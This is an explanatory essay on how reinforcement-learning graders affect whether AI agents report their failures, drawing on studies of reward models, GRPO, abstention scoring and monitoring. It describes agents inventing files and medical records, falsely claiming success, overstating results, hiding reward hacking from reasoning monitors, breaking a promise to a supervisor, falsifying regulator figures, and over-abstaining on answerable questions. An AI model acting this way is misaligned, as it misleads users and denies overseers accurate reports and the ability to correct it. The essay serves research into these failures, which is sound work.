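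A grader can become biased by accident. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that this kind of training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that reward models can penalise a model for declining to answer. If raters prefer a confident tone, a reward model that imitates them may mark down "I could not get this to work".

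### How a score reaches the words of a report

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times. The grader scores each attempt, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each score. It then makes the words of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the repair and two succeed. Of the six failures, three end with an admission, two end silently, and one ends with a false claim of success. The perfect grader gives each success a 1 and each failure a 0, so the average score is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Some versions of GRPO then rescale these differences, which changes their size but not their sign.

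A score of 0 acts as a penalty whenever another attempt in the group has succeeded. Going unrewarded has the same effect on captains who compete for top ratings.

The −0.25 also applies to the whole attempt. If an agent writes 300 lines of bad code and one honest sentence about it, training makes both less likely. A colonel who reads that 17 soldiers are untrained can be annoyed about the lack of training and grateful for the accurate figure, but a single score applies the same penalty to the code and the admission.

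But silent failures and false claims also get −0.25, so the perfect grader does not single out admissions. The other two graders treat the endings differently. The next table shows how far each attempt in the example falls above or below the group average, assuming the one false claim fools the fallible grader.

| Ending | Number of attempts | Perfect grader | Fallible grader, fooled once | Biased grader |
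|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 2 | +0.75 | +0.625 | +0.825 |
| Failure, admitted | 3 | −0.25 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Failure, silent | 2 | −0.25 | −0.375 | −0.175 |
| Failure, claimed as success | 1 | −0.25 | +0.625 | −0.175 |

With these numbers, admitting failure does equally badly under the fallible and biased graders. But under the fallible grader, staying silent does just as badly, and falsely claiming success gains as much as actually succeeding.

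The two graders differ most when the task is too hard and all eight attempts fail. The perfect grader scores every attempt 0, so none is above or below average and the model learns nothing. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that attempts in its own groups of eight carry no learning signal when they tie on reward. If one bluff fools the fallible grader, it scores 0.875 above average and the other seven attempts, including any honest admissions, score 0.125 below, so the model can learn only to bluff. If four of the eight attempts claim success, the chance that at least one fools the grader is about 34 percent.

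### Why admissions may suffer anyway

Only failed attempts can include an admission of failure. In any group that contains both successes and failures, attempts with an admission therefore score below average, so training makes admissions less likely even if the grader never reads them.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how this happens. They call it hitchhiking when a trait that the reward does not target becomes more or less common because of the company it keeps. For a trait that an observer can read off the output, the change in its average level after one update is

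change in trait = Cov(ω, *s*)

Here *s* measures the trait in each output, for example 1 if it contains an admission and 0 if it doesn't, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. If outputs with the trait tend to become less likely, the covariance is negative and the trait declines. This relationship is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next under natural selection.

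Suppose one update under the perfect grader makes each successful attempt 7.5 percent more likely and each failed one 2.5 percent less likely. The share of attempts that fail drops from 75 percent to about 73.1 percent, and the share that contain an admission drops from 37.5 percent to about 36.6 percent. Admissions become rarer only because the model fails less often. So far this is harmless, because the model still admits half of its failures, and that is the share users need to know.

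This calculation assumes the update can change each attempt's probability without affecting the others. In a real model the same parameters produce every output, so making a sentence less likely in one place tends to make similar sentences less likely elsewhere. In the example, the three admissions receive a combined push of −0.75, and the three statements that the repair works, two true and one false, receive +1.25. If little in the model's working separates a good repair from a bad one, training it to write "the repair works" after successes will also make it write that after failures. The effect should be weaker if the agent has just run a test and has the words "test failed" in its context.

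Soubki and his co-authors found evidence that habits can spread this way. They trained a simple artificial policy, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and gave some answers a trait that didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones. They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

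The arithmetic result only partly parallels the case of admissions. Following a suggestion that is right half the time helps on a four-option question, whereas leaving out an admission never repairs software. The experiment does show a habit spreading from cases where it helps to cases where it doesn't, just as the claim "the repair works" would have to spread from successes to failures. The artificial policy is a closer parallel because its trait had no effect on the reward, but it contained no language. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied admissions directly and found that credit assignment disfavored them in all 517 relevant groups, though they could not establish that this explains how often models admit failure.

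Admissions may also become rarer or more common by chance. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) derives a formula in which training encourages or discourages a feature of an output in proportion to the difference in success between outputs with and without it. Among failed attempts under the perfect grader, that difference is zero, so training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage admitting failure. Nothing keeps the habit stable either, so it can drift while the model gets better at the task.

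Small pushes can add up because developers repeat them often. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning for one model.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

An agent that doubts it can do a task can try anyway or abstain, which means declining to answer or act. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who guesses a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of gaining a point and no chance of losing one, while a blank always scores zero.

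Kalai and his co-authors proved that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They also asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three tries.

The same reasoning applies to agents that act. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only success earns reward, a safe fallback always has a lower expected reward than a long-shot attempt. An agent trained this way will attempt more tasks it cannot do, and so have more failures to admit or hide.

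Nine of the ten popular language-model tests that Kalai and his co-authors reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". SWE-bench, one of the nine, grades models on whether their software repairs pass a set of tests. Developers use such tests of finished models to choose between models and training methods, even though the scores are not rewards in training. A method that makes a model more candid but slightly less accurate will therefore look worse than the one it replaces.

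Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If developers want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. The first figure is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

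If *t* is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version of the study misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80 percent likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. One that is 70 percent likely to be right should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. At 75 percent, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of 0.

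Kalai and his co-authors say the question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some exams do. Otherwise the model has no indication of how cautious to be. The right level of caution varies because some errors do more harm than others. Making up the weight limit of a lift, for example, does more harm than making up the meaning of an acronym.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's share of correct answers from 71 to 61 percent, a worse result under ordinary scoring. With one point off for each error, the same change raised the Google model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

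The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the two-answer check, all four gave so many wrong answers with penalties of 3 or 9 points per error that they would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" every time. This is a reason to put the penalty into training as well as into the instructions, though the study did not test that. Another is that users rarely tell a model how confident it should be before it answers.

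The formula also works for false claims of success, with the chance of fooling the grader in place of the chance of being right. If a false claim fools the grader one time in ten, it scores worse on average than admitting failure once the grader deducts more than 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11 points, for each false claim it catches. The agent would then lose more by getting caught than by confessing, which was not true for the captain. Developers have some reason to allow good guesses, because a guess may turn out to be right and help somebody, but a false report of success helps nobody, however likely it is to fool the grader.

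### How training differs from an officer's position

The captain hides a failure because he foresees what will happen if he reports it, but a model in training can learn to hide failures without foreseeing anything. Suppose it claims success after a few of its failures for no particular reason, and the grader accepts some of these claims. Each time the grader accepts one, the update makes such claims a little more likely. After enough updates, the model may make them routinely, as if it had worked out that doing so raises its score, although only the training program compared scores.

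Some models may still reason more like the captain. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model of training, distinguishes behaviour that earns a high reward without any thought of reward from reasoning that seeks reward. It suggests that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely. Schoen, who works on scheming at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, writes that in enough training tasks models do reason about a literal "grader" and search for one. A model that reasons this way could leave out an admission because it predicts that the admission would score badly. That calculation would resemble the captain's, but it would not show that the model feared anything.

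The agent also has no career record. A failed attempt in training changes the model's parameters slightly but, unlike a captain's bad evaluation report, leaves nothing for the next grader to consult. GRPO ranks attempts against each other, much as a promotion board ranks officers, but it makes a new comparison for each task, and a low rank does not end the model's training.

The effects of training can still last after grading ends. A captain who moves to a more forgiving colonel's command can decide to report honestly, even if habit makes that difficult. When a developer releases a trained model, the scoring stops, but the habits remain in its parameters. The model can go on claiming success until further training changes those habits or an instruction overrides them.

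A model may also have learned to hide failure before any reinforcement learning began. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people. Some of those people hid or softened bad news because they feared their bosses or thought it kinder. A model that predicts such text well can reproduce the writers' habits without having their reasons. The training text also includes candid accounts of failure, such as programmers asking strangers why their code won't run, so which habit appears probably depends on the prompt and on later training. Feng and his co-authors found that, before their own training began, one model given no instruction to report failures admitted none of them. Its developer had already trained it to follow instructions, though, so human text may not be the cause.

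The habits a model has before reinforcement learning affect how it turns out, which Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that even random scores can reinforce answers a model already tends to give, at least when the training tasks are narrow. If the same holds for reports, a model that usually doesn't report its failures could report even fewer of them under a perfect grader.

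A grader can also score only what the model actually does. A fallible grader can't reward false claims of success if the model never makes them, but text written by people contains many claims of success for a model to imitate. Even a grader that gave extra points for admitting failure couldn't award them if the model never did so.

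## Do trained AI agents hide their failures?

AI agents often leave failures out of their reports, and some do so in most of the cases that researchers have set up. Counting these omissions isn't enough to show whether training caused them. Researchers also have to change the training, or the information a model is given about it, and see whether the reports change.

### Agents with broken tools

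In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics to agents built on 11 popular models. Each task contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. The instructions did not pressure the agents to lie or warn them against making things up.

The researchers were looking for what they call upward deception, by analogy with employees who mislead their bosses. They define it as

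Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

Here *g* is the user's goal, *R* is the agent's final report, and *τ* is the full record of what the agent did. Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the inequality holds only when the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure.

This definition leaves out intent. An agent that never noticed its own failure would count as hiding it, whereas a captain conceals a failure only if he knows about it. But some agents did have evidence of their failure. Their logs contain lines such as "Dose found: None", and an agent that could not find the right dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, picked a number anyway and wrote a plausible explanation for it.

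There were five kinds of task, with 40 of each.

| Obstacle | What counted against the agent | Lowest rate among the 11 models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working tool for reading the file | Answering without mentioning the problem | 27.5% | 97.5% |
| File did not contain the answer | Answering without mentioning the problem | 55% | 90% |
| File unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | Using the other file without saying so | 2.5% | 90% |
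| No tool for downloading the file | Not mentioning the failed download | 30% | 97.5% |
| File did not exist online | Not mentioning the failed download | 0% | 82.5% |

In the worst cases, the agent made up a document, such as a medical record or a policy report, saved it under the name the user had asked for, and analysed it as if it had come from the internet. When the file did not exist online, six of the 11 models did this more than half the time. The count was lenient because it excluded any case where the agent's report or the file itself hinted that the contents were synthetic.

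OpenAI's GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but it labelled them, so under that rule it scored zero for invented files when the real one did not exist. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had worked on reducing deception in GPT-5. Yet in a very similar situation, when the download tool was missing, the same model failed to mention the problem in 72.5 percent of cases.

Some of the instructions left the agent little room for an honest answer, such as those telling it to pick one of several options or to reply only in a fixed format. The captain with 103 trained soldiers faces the same difficulty when a form has a single box for a percentage. Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement and retested three of the models. Unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for one, from 87.5 to 52.5 percent for another, and from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi-k2.

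Asking for honesty also helped. When the instructions told the same three models to report problems and not to guess, the share of failures they left out fell from 63.8 to 25 percent, from 77.5 to 30 percent and from 83.3 to 50 percent. The models can evidently report failures and often do when asked, though even then they left out at least a quarter of them.

Guo and colleagues removed the follow-up task, so the agent only had to download the file and say whether it had done so. The three models then admitted to somewhat more of the failed downloads, but they made up files about as often as before or slightly more often.

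### What these counts can't show

GPT-5 judged the answers and was also one of the 11 models tested. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates describe agents that developers have since replaced. More importantly, Guo and colleagues compared finished models without changing their training, so they could not tell whether a high rate came from reinforcement learning, from the human writing that the models first learned to predict, or from the wording of the task.

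Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. One is that training favours answers that look helpful and complete, so an agent without the facts still produces something that looks like an answer. The other is that "file not found" is a weak signal, one line of text among many, and the agent treats it as a minor glitch. If the second is right, the fault lies in how the agent handles errors, and changing the reward for honesty might do little.

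Calling this behaviour "deception" can also go beyond the evidence. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before anybody bases critical safety decisions on them. The invented medical records are a serious problem for a hospital whatever the explanation, but a remedy designed for a dishonest agent may not help with one that loses track of its errors.

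OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor had. The new models did no worse on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, much as a direct request had helped the 2025 models.

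Agents also overstate partial success. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. They may have judged their own work poorly, which is common enough among human researchers.

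### One model trained 20 times

To learn how an outcome-only reward affects honesty, researchers need a model whose honesty they measured before training. Feng and colleagues made one from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They gave it an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, in which it has to combine four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A program can check the answer, so it is clear which attempts failed.

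The model first trained on 1,000 worked examples, of which 865 were correct solutions and 135 ended with an admission that the search had failed. Afterward, it admitted 67.7 percent of its failures on the test problems. It then went through 300 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, which scores several attempts at a task against each other. The grader checked the arithmetic perfectly and gave no points for anything the model wrote about its work.

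Feng and colleagues ran this training 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the randomness in the model's answers. The resulting models were about equally good at Countdown, each solving between 34 and 49 percent of the test problems, but the share of its failures that each model admitted ranged from 25.7 to 90.3 percent.

Suppose a user gives the most and least candid of these models 100 puzzles each, and both fail on 60. The user would learn of about 54 failures from the most candid model and about 15 from the least candid. A developer who looked only at how many puzzles each model solved would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

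Training hardly changed the average admission rate, which was 62.8 percent across the 20 runs, compared with 67.7 percent for the starting model. Ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below. If outcome-only reward steadily punished admissions, most runs should have ended lower. The result fits the idea that a perfect grader neither encourages nor discourages admissions among failed attempts, so the rate can drift in either direction.

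Feng and colleagues chose 20 test problems on which the starting model had failed and reported the failure. One could object to this selection, but the spread was just as wide on the other 80 problems in their set, from 12 to 88 percent.

A model that doesn't admit a failure may stop, or it may claim to have succeeded. In one false claim quoted by Feng and colleagues, the model reaches the target of 10, writes "Yes!", verifies its sum, and then submits an answer that comes to 15. Across the 20 runs, such claims made up 9 to 28 percent of failures. The grader never gave a point for a false claim, so models can make them without being rewarded. These figures come from the end of training, so we can't tell from them whether training made false claims more or less common.

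### Why the runs came out differently

Feng and colleagues also found large differences when they kept the random seed fixed and changed only how the computer grouped the attempts when it did its sums. Across six groupings, the share of failures admitted ranged from 18.6 to 84.8 percent. Grouping can affect the result because computers round the numbers they store, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When the researchers repeated a run with the same grouping, they got exactly the same model in all five checks.

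Runs could also diverge well into training. Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through training and continued from there ten times, with different random choices each time. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the ten continuations ended with admission rates between 11 and 88 percent, though the typical spread was much smaller. All ten had the same reward, earlier training and puzzles, so different incentives can't explain why they diverged.

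The finding isn't specific to admitting failure. In another experiment, the researchers taught a model to begin a random half of its answers with "Thanks for the question." After reinforcement learning, it did so anywhere from 0 to 90 percent of the time. They then taught it to use the phrase when the prompt ended with "Marker: A" and leave it out when it ended with "Marker: B". At the end of training, 19 of the 20 models followed this rule perfectly.

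The researchers also taught models to write "Roses are red, violets are blue" when they failed, instead of admitting it. The sentence's frequency drifted between 10 and 91 percent, about as widely as that of a real admission. The frequency of a different nonsense sentence, about a copper kettle, was steadier. Most likely, training preserves a habit when something in the task clearly calls for it, and otherwise its frequency drifts, whether or not the habit involves honesty.

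This kind of training puts a small penalty on admissions of failure because they occur only in failed attempts. The penalty appeared in all 517 relevant groups, but it matters only if it changes how often the model admits failure.

To test that, they excluded the words of the admission from the training update and trained on the rest of the attempt as usual. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, this raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points. In three larger experiments, with 15, 20 and 20 pairs, the rate changed by +5, +4.5 and −0.6 points, all of which could be due to chance. The large increase in the pilot was probably due to chance too. But the runs varied so much that a real effect of ten points could have gone unnoticed, so the penalty may still matter somewhat.

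Feng and colleagues also tested what would prompt a silent model to admit its failure. They cut off its answer after its last attempt at the puzzle and added a blank line, because a blank line had come just before each admission in the original lessons. The average admission rate rose from 71 to 83 percent, though restarting the model alone accounted for about five of those 12 points. Telling the model that its attempt was wrong made little further difference, but supplying the first two words of an admission raised the rate by another 14 points.

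This experiment suggests that in these small models an admission depends more on a cue to start writing it, such as a new paragraph, than on any weighing of consequences. A captain who had decided to hide a shortfall would not report it because someone started a new paragraph for him. The experiment can't show whether a model that didn't admit a mistake had recognised it.

### Larger models and longer training

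Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and with a second task, which was to find the shortest path through a grid. The table lists model sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| OLMo 1, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
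| Qwen 1.5, shortest path | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Qwen 7, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Qwen 32, Countdown | 8 | 17–100% | 30–62% |

Drift therefore occurs in more than one model, but the evidence is weaker for the larger ones because their skill at the task also varied considerably. False claims of success were also more common in the 7-billion-parameter model, where they made up between 2 and 59 percent of failures, with an average of 27 percent.

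Feng and colleagues told the largest model to report its failures but didn't train it to do so. Before reinforcement learning, it reported about 64 percent of them. The wide spread afterwards indicates that the drift doesn't depend on such artificial training.

Some combinations gave more consistent results. Eight runs with another training method, PPO, all ended between 67 and 81 percent, and a few runs of Microsoft's Phi-4 all stayed candid. Feng and colleagues also reduced the variation by penalising a model for departing from its starting behaviour on failed attempts.

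The most worrying result comes from three runs of the smallest Qwen model that the researchers continued to 600 steps. By the end, the models admitted 4, 0 and 0 percent of their failures according to the main measure, which searches for set phrases such as "unable to find". A broader measure still found admissions in 10 to 22 percent of failures. The gap was far larger in a run of another small model, because that model had started to word its admissions differently. The phrase search found admissions in only 7 percent of its failures, while broader searches found them in about 90 percent.

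Five runs of the 7-billion-parameter model also went to 600 steps, and their final admission rates ranged from 0 to 92 percent. Long training may gradually reduce admissions, or it may just give the rate more time to drift. Eight runs are too few to tell which. The question matters because commercial training is much longer. Each of the 20 main runs involved 9,600 attempts, while Reflection's four-week run generated more than 100 million.

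### A penalty that silenced the model

The perfect grader ignores admissions. In October 2026 Google described what happened when a model was worse off for admitting to shortcuts in its reasoning, the notes it writes for itself before it answers. Taking shortcuts, also known as reward hacking, means getting a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing software that passes the tests but doesn't work.

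Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any Google product, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A model that took a shortcut silently was therefore more likely to escape the penalty than one that discussed it. Over the course of training, hacking vocabulary became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

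If the features track real shortcuts, a rough calculation gives 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. But someone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for talk of hacking would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty. The talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in the second run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which reinforcement learning might have produced anyway.

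The penalty was for taking shortcuts, and nobody at Google meant to discourage candour. But a grader that detects shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning will mostly penalise the ones the model mentions, just as a headquarters without inspectors mostly punishes the failures its units report. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

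Google's run is the closest thing in the evidence to a grader that takes points off for an admission, but it was a single small run, and the model was writing notes, not reporting to a user. A penalty on final reports might work the same way, since the training method does not distinguish between the two kinds of text, but the run did not test that.

### Pleasing the grader

A fallible grader, which sometimes accepts a false claim, ought to be the most dangerous kind, because it rewards the model for fooling it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to demonstrate this. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward stands in for human approval. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Wen and colleagues found that the training made the models more convincing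 but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for questions about a text and by 18.3 percent for programming.

That evidence now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original code, which they say made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but the experiment people usually cite for this may show only what happens when the grader is badly broken.

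*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader will reward. The study used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. That run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training, so these copies are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

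Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained each copy of a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leaders want. The documents never describe how a model behaves, so the model has no behavior to imitate. The researchers could not just tell the model what its grader rewarded, because capable models tend to suspect a test. In one transcript, a model reasons that it should side with users because the graders will reward that.

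In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders insist on finishing the task at all costs. A model that prioritized its developers' wishes would be more honest after reading the first version, and one that prioritized its score would be more honest after reading the second.

Højmark and colleagues then gave the model a programming task that it could not finish without a certain file-editing tool. To proceed, it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. It could keep the promise and admit that it had failed, or break the promise and succeed.

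| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| From early in training | 40% | 24% |
| From late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy did what it believed the grader wanted, even though it had learned that its developers wanted the opposite. In one transcript, it noted that the tests would fail if it stayed honest, decided to make the promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception". The researchers chose that transcript because it was striking, but each percentage comes from about 300 attempts.

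Before it read any of the documents, the late copy already broke its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. It may have learned in training that finishing mattered most, in which case the documents only confirmed this. The drop to 9 percent is more hopeful because it shows that a belief about the reward could nearly remove the dishonesty, though it is less reassuring that the honesty depended on that belief.

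The same thing happened in a second test, where the model would be worse off if it didn't falsify figures in a report to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader had a large effect on how often the late copy falsified the figures, but only a small effect on how often the early copy did.

Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences unrelated to honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As training progressed, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law on code style. When the documents set two of these other sources against each other, the model's choices changed much less. Training had apparently made the model give more weight to the grader's preferences without making it more obedient in general.

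Rewarding a model for cheating seems to have a similar effect. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on programming tasks, which it learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues ran a version of their quotation-mark experiment on it, with a different choice of coding style. The grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86. In a second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, the shift grew much less, from 2 points to 15.

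This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to be dishonest when it expects dishonesty to score better. Because the researchers changed this expectation and then watched the model's behaviour, they did not have to infer its motives from what it wrote. In their other tests, the o3 copies wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed some cases.

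The study's trend comes from a single training run of one model on short programming tasks, and it may be peculiar to that run. The invented documents also describe situations much like the test. They may have changed more than the one belief, since the early copy broke its promise less often after reading either version of them than before.

Højmark's test also differs from an ordinary failed repair, because the model in the test had a forbidden way to succeed and used it. An agent that can't repair the software at all can only choose what to write in its report. Nobody has yet trained copies of the same model with different graders (one perfect, one fallible and one biased) and counted how many of its failures each copy reports to a user.

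## Can training reward an honest report without rewarding failure?

A developer who wants an AI agent to stop before it breaks something has to decide how much to reward stopping. Without a reward, the agent loses nothing by attempting a task it will almost certainly fail. If the reward is too large, the agent does best by never trying. Rewarding the agent for admitting a failure afterwards carries a similar risk, because failing is easier than succeeding.

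### What stopping should earn

Arora and colleagues use a reward with three levels. Success earns 1, an error earns 0, and a safe fallback, such as undoing the changes or answering "I don't know", earns an amount *c* in between. If *c* is 0.4, an attempt earns more on average than the fallback only when its chance of success is above 40 percent. This is Kalai's confidence threshold with a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors.

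The arithmetic is right for an agent that already has accurate estimates of its chances of success, but a model in training has to learn them while the reward is changing its behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this with a small neural network in a maze. It could look for the goal or take an always-clear passage to a safe square. Every maze was solvable, and at first the network solved about a fifth of them. Under ordinary training with *c* at 0.1, it stopped going to the safe square and made many errors. At 0.2 it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, it ended up going to the safe square every time.

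At the start, an attempt to solve the maze earned about 0.2 on average, while a safe square earned 0.4. Training therefore made attempts rarer before the network had learned to solve more mazes, which left it little to learn from. Arora and colleagues proved that the gradient, the signal used to adjust the model during training, shrinks towards zero as one outcome becomes much more likely than the others. If a model takes the safe option 99.9 percent of the time, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight runs will include anything else. In the remaining groups, all eight runs get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

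Their remedy is to change what training maximises. For a given task, let *S* be the model's chance of success and *E* its chance of an error. Instead of the average reward, they maximise

(1 − *c*) × log *S* + *c* × log(1 − *E*)

Doubling the success rate adds the same amount to log *S* whether the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent or from 10 to 20 percent, so a rare success still has a strong effect on a model that nearly always falls back.

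A drawback of the formula is that it never favours giving up completely, because log *S* drops without limit as *S* approaches zero. With *c* at 0.4, a model that succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts at a task and can't tell the good attempts from the bad would maximise its average reward by never trying. But it would maximise the logarithmic formula by trying two times in three. With *c* at 0.8, that figure is still about two in nine. A developer who wants real caution may therefore need a higher *c* than the simple break-even calculation suggests.

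The results are still good. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems at five values of *c*, each with its own instruction, from "be very optimistic" to "be quite careful". On problems from AIME, a hard American competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points. The share of answers that were right rose from about one in five at the boldest setting to up to two in three at the most cautious.

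The researchers also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game. Avoiding every mine without finishing the board counted as a fallback.

| Training objective | Reward for fallback (*c*) | Games won | Games lost to a mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for fallback | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| Logarithmic | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| Logarithmic | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| Logarithmic | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
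| Average reward | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The model in the last row never won or lost because it always took the fallback. Surprisingly, a reward for playing safe could also produce more wins. Arora and colleagues suspect that caution led the model to safer boards that were easier to finish. The model with no reward for the fallback hit most of its mines late in the game, when a gamble was often its only chance to score.

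In nearly all of these cases, the model answers "I don't know" before it has given anyone a wrong answer, so it is not admitting a failure. In some of the reasoning that Arora and colleagues quote, the model flags a possible mistake in its own working and then stops, which is the closest their experiments come to an admission. They did not test coding agents, so nobody knows whether a model trained this way would tell a user that it had broken the software.

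A grader can reward abstention without checking anything, because any answer of "I don't know" counts as abstaining. But this means the grader also rewards a model for abstaining on a problem it could have solved.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

Training that penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions can teach a model to abstain even on questions it would get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small language model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer was large enough that a model answering every question would lose points overall. The researchers tested the model on 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten training steps, its median chance of answering one fell from almost 100 percent to less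 than 1 percent. When the researchers made it answer, it still got 94 to 97 percent right.

In a comparison run, Che and colleagues stopped the scores on hard questions from affecting the model, and it continued to answer the easy ones. Without this change, abstaining had evidently spread from the hard questions to the easy ones. A larger model also stopped answering and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

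Developers often try to prevent such accidents by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting version. Che and colleagues proved that the usual penalty fails here because its influence weakens along with the reward's as the model approaches total silence.

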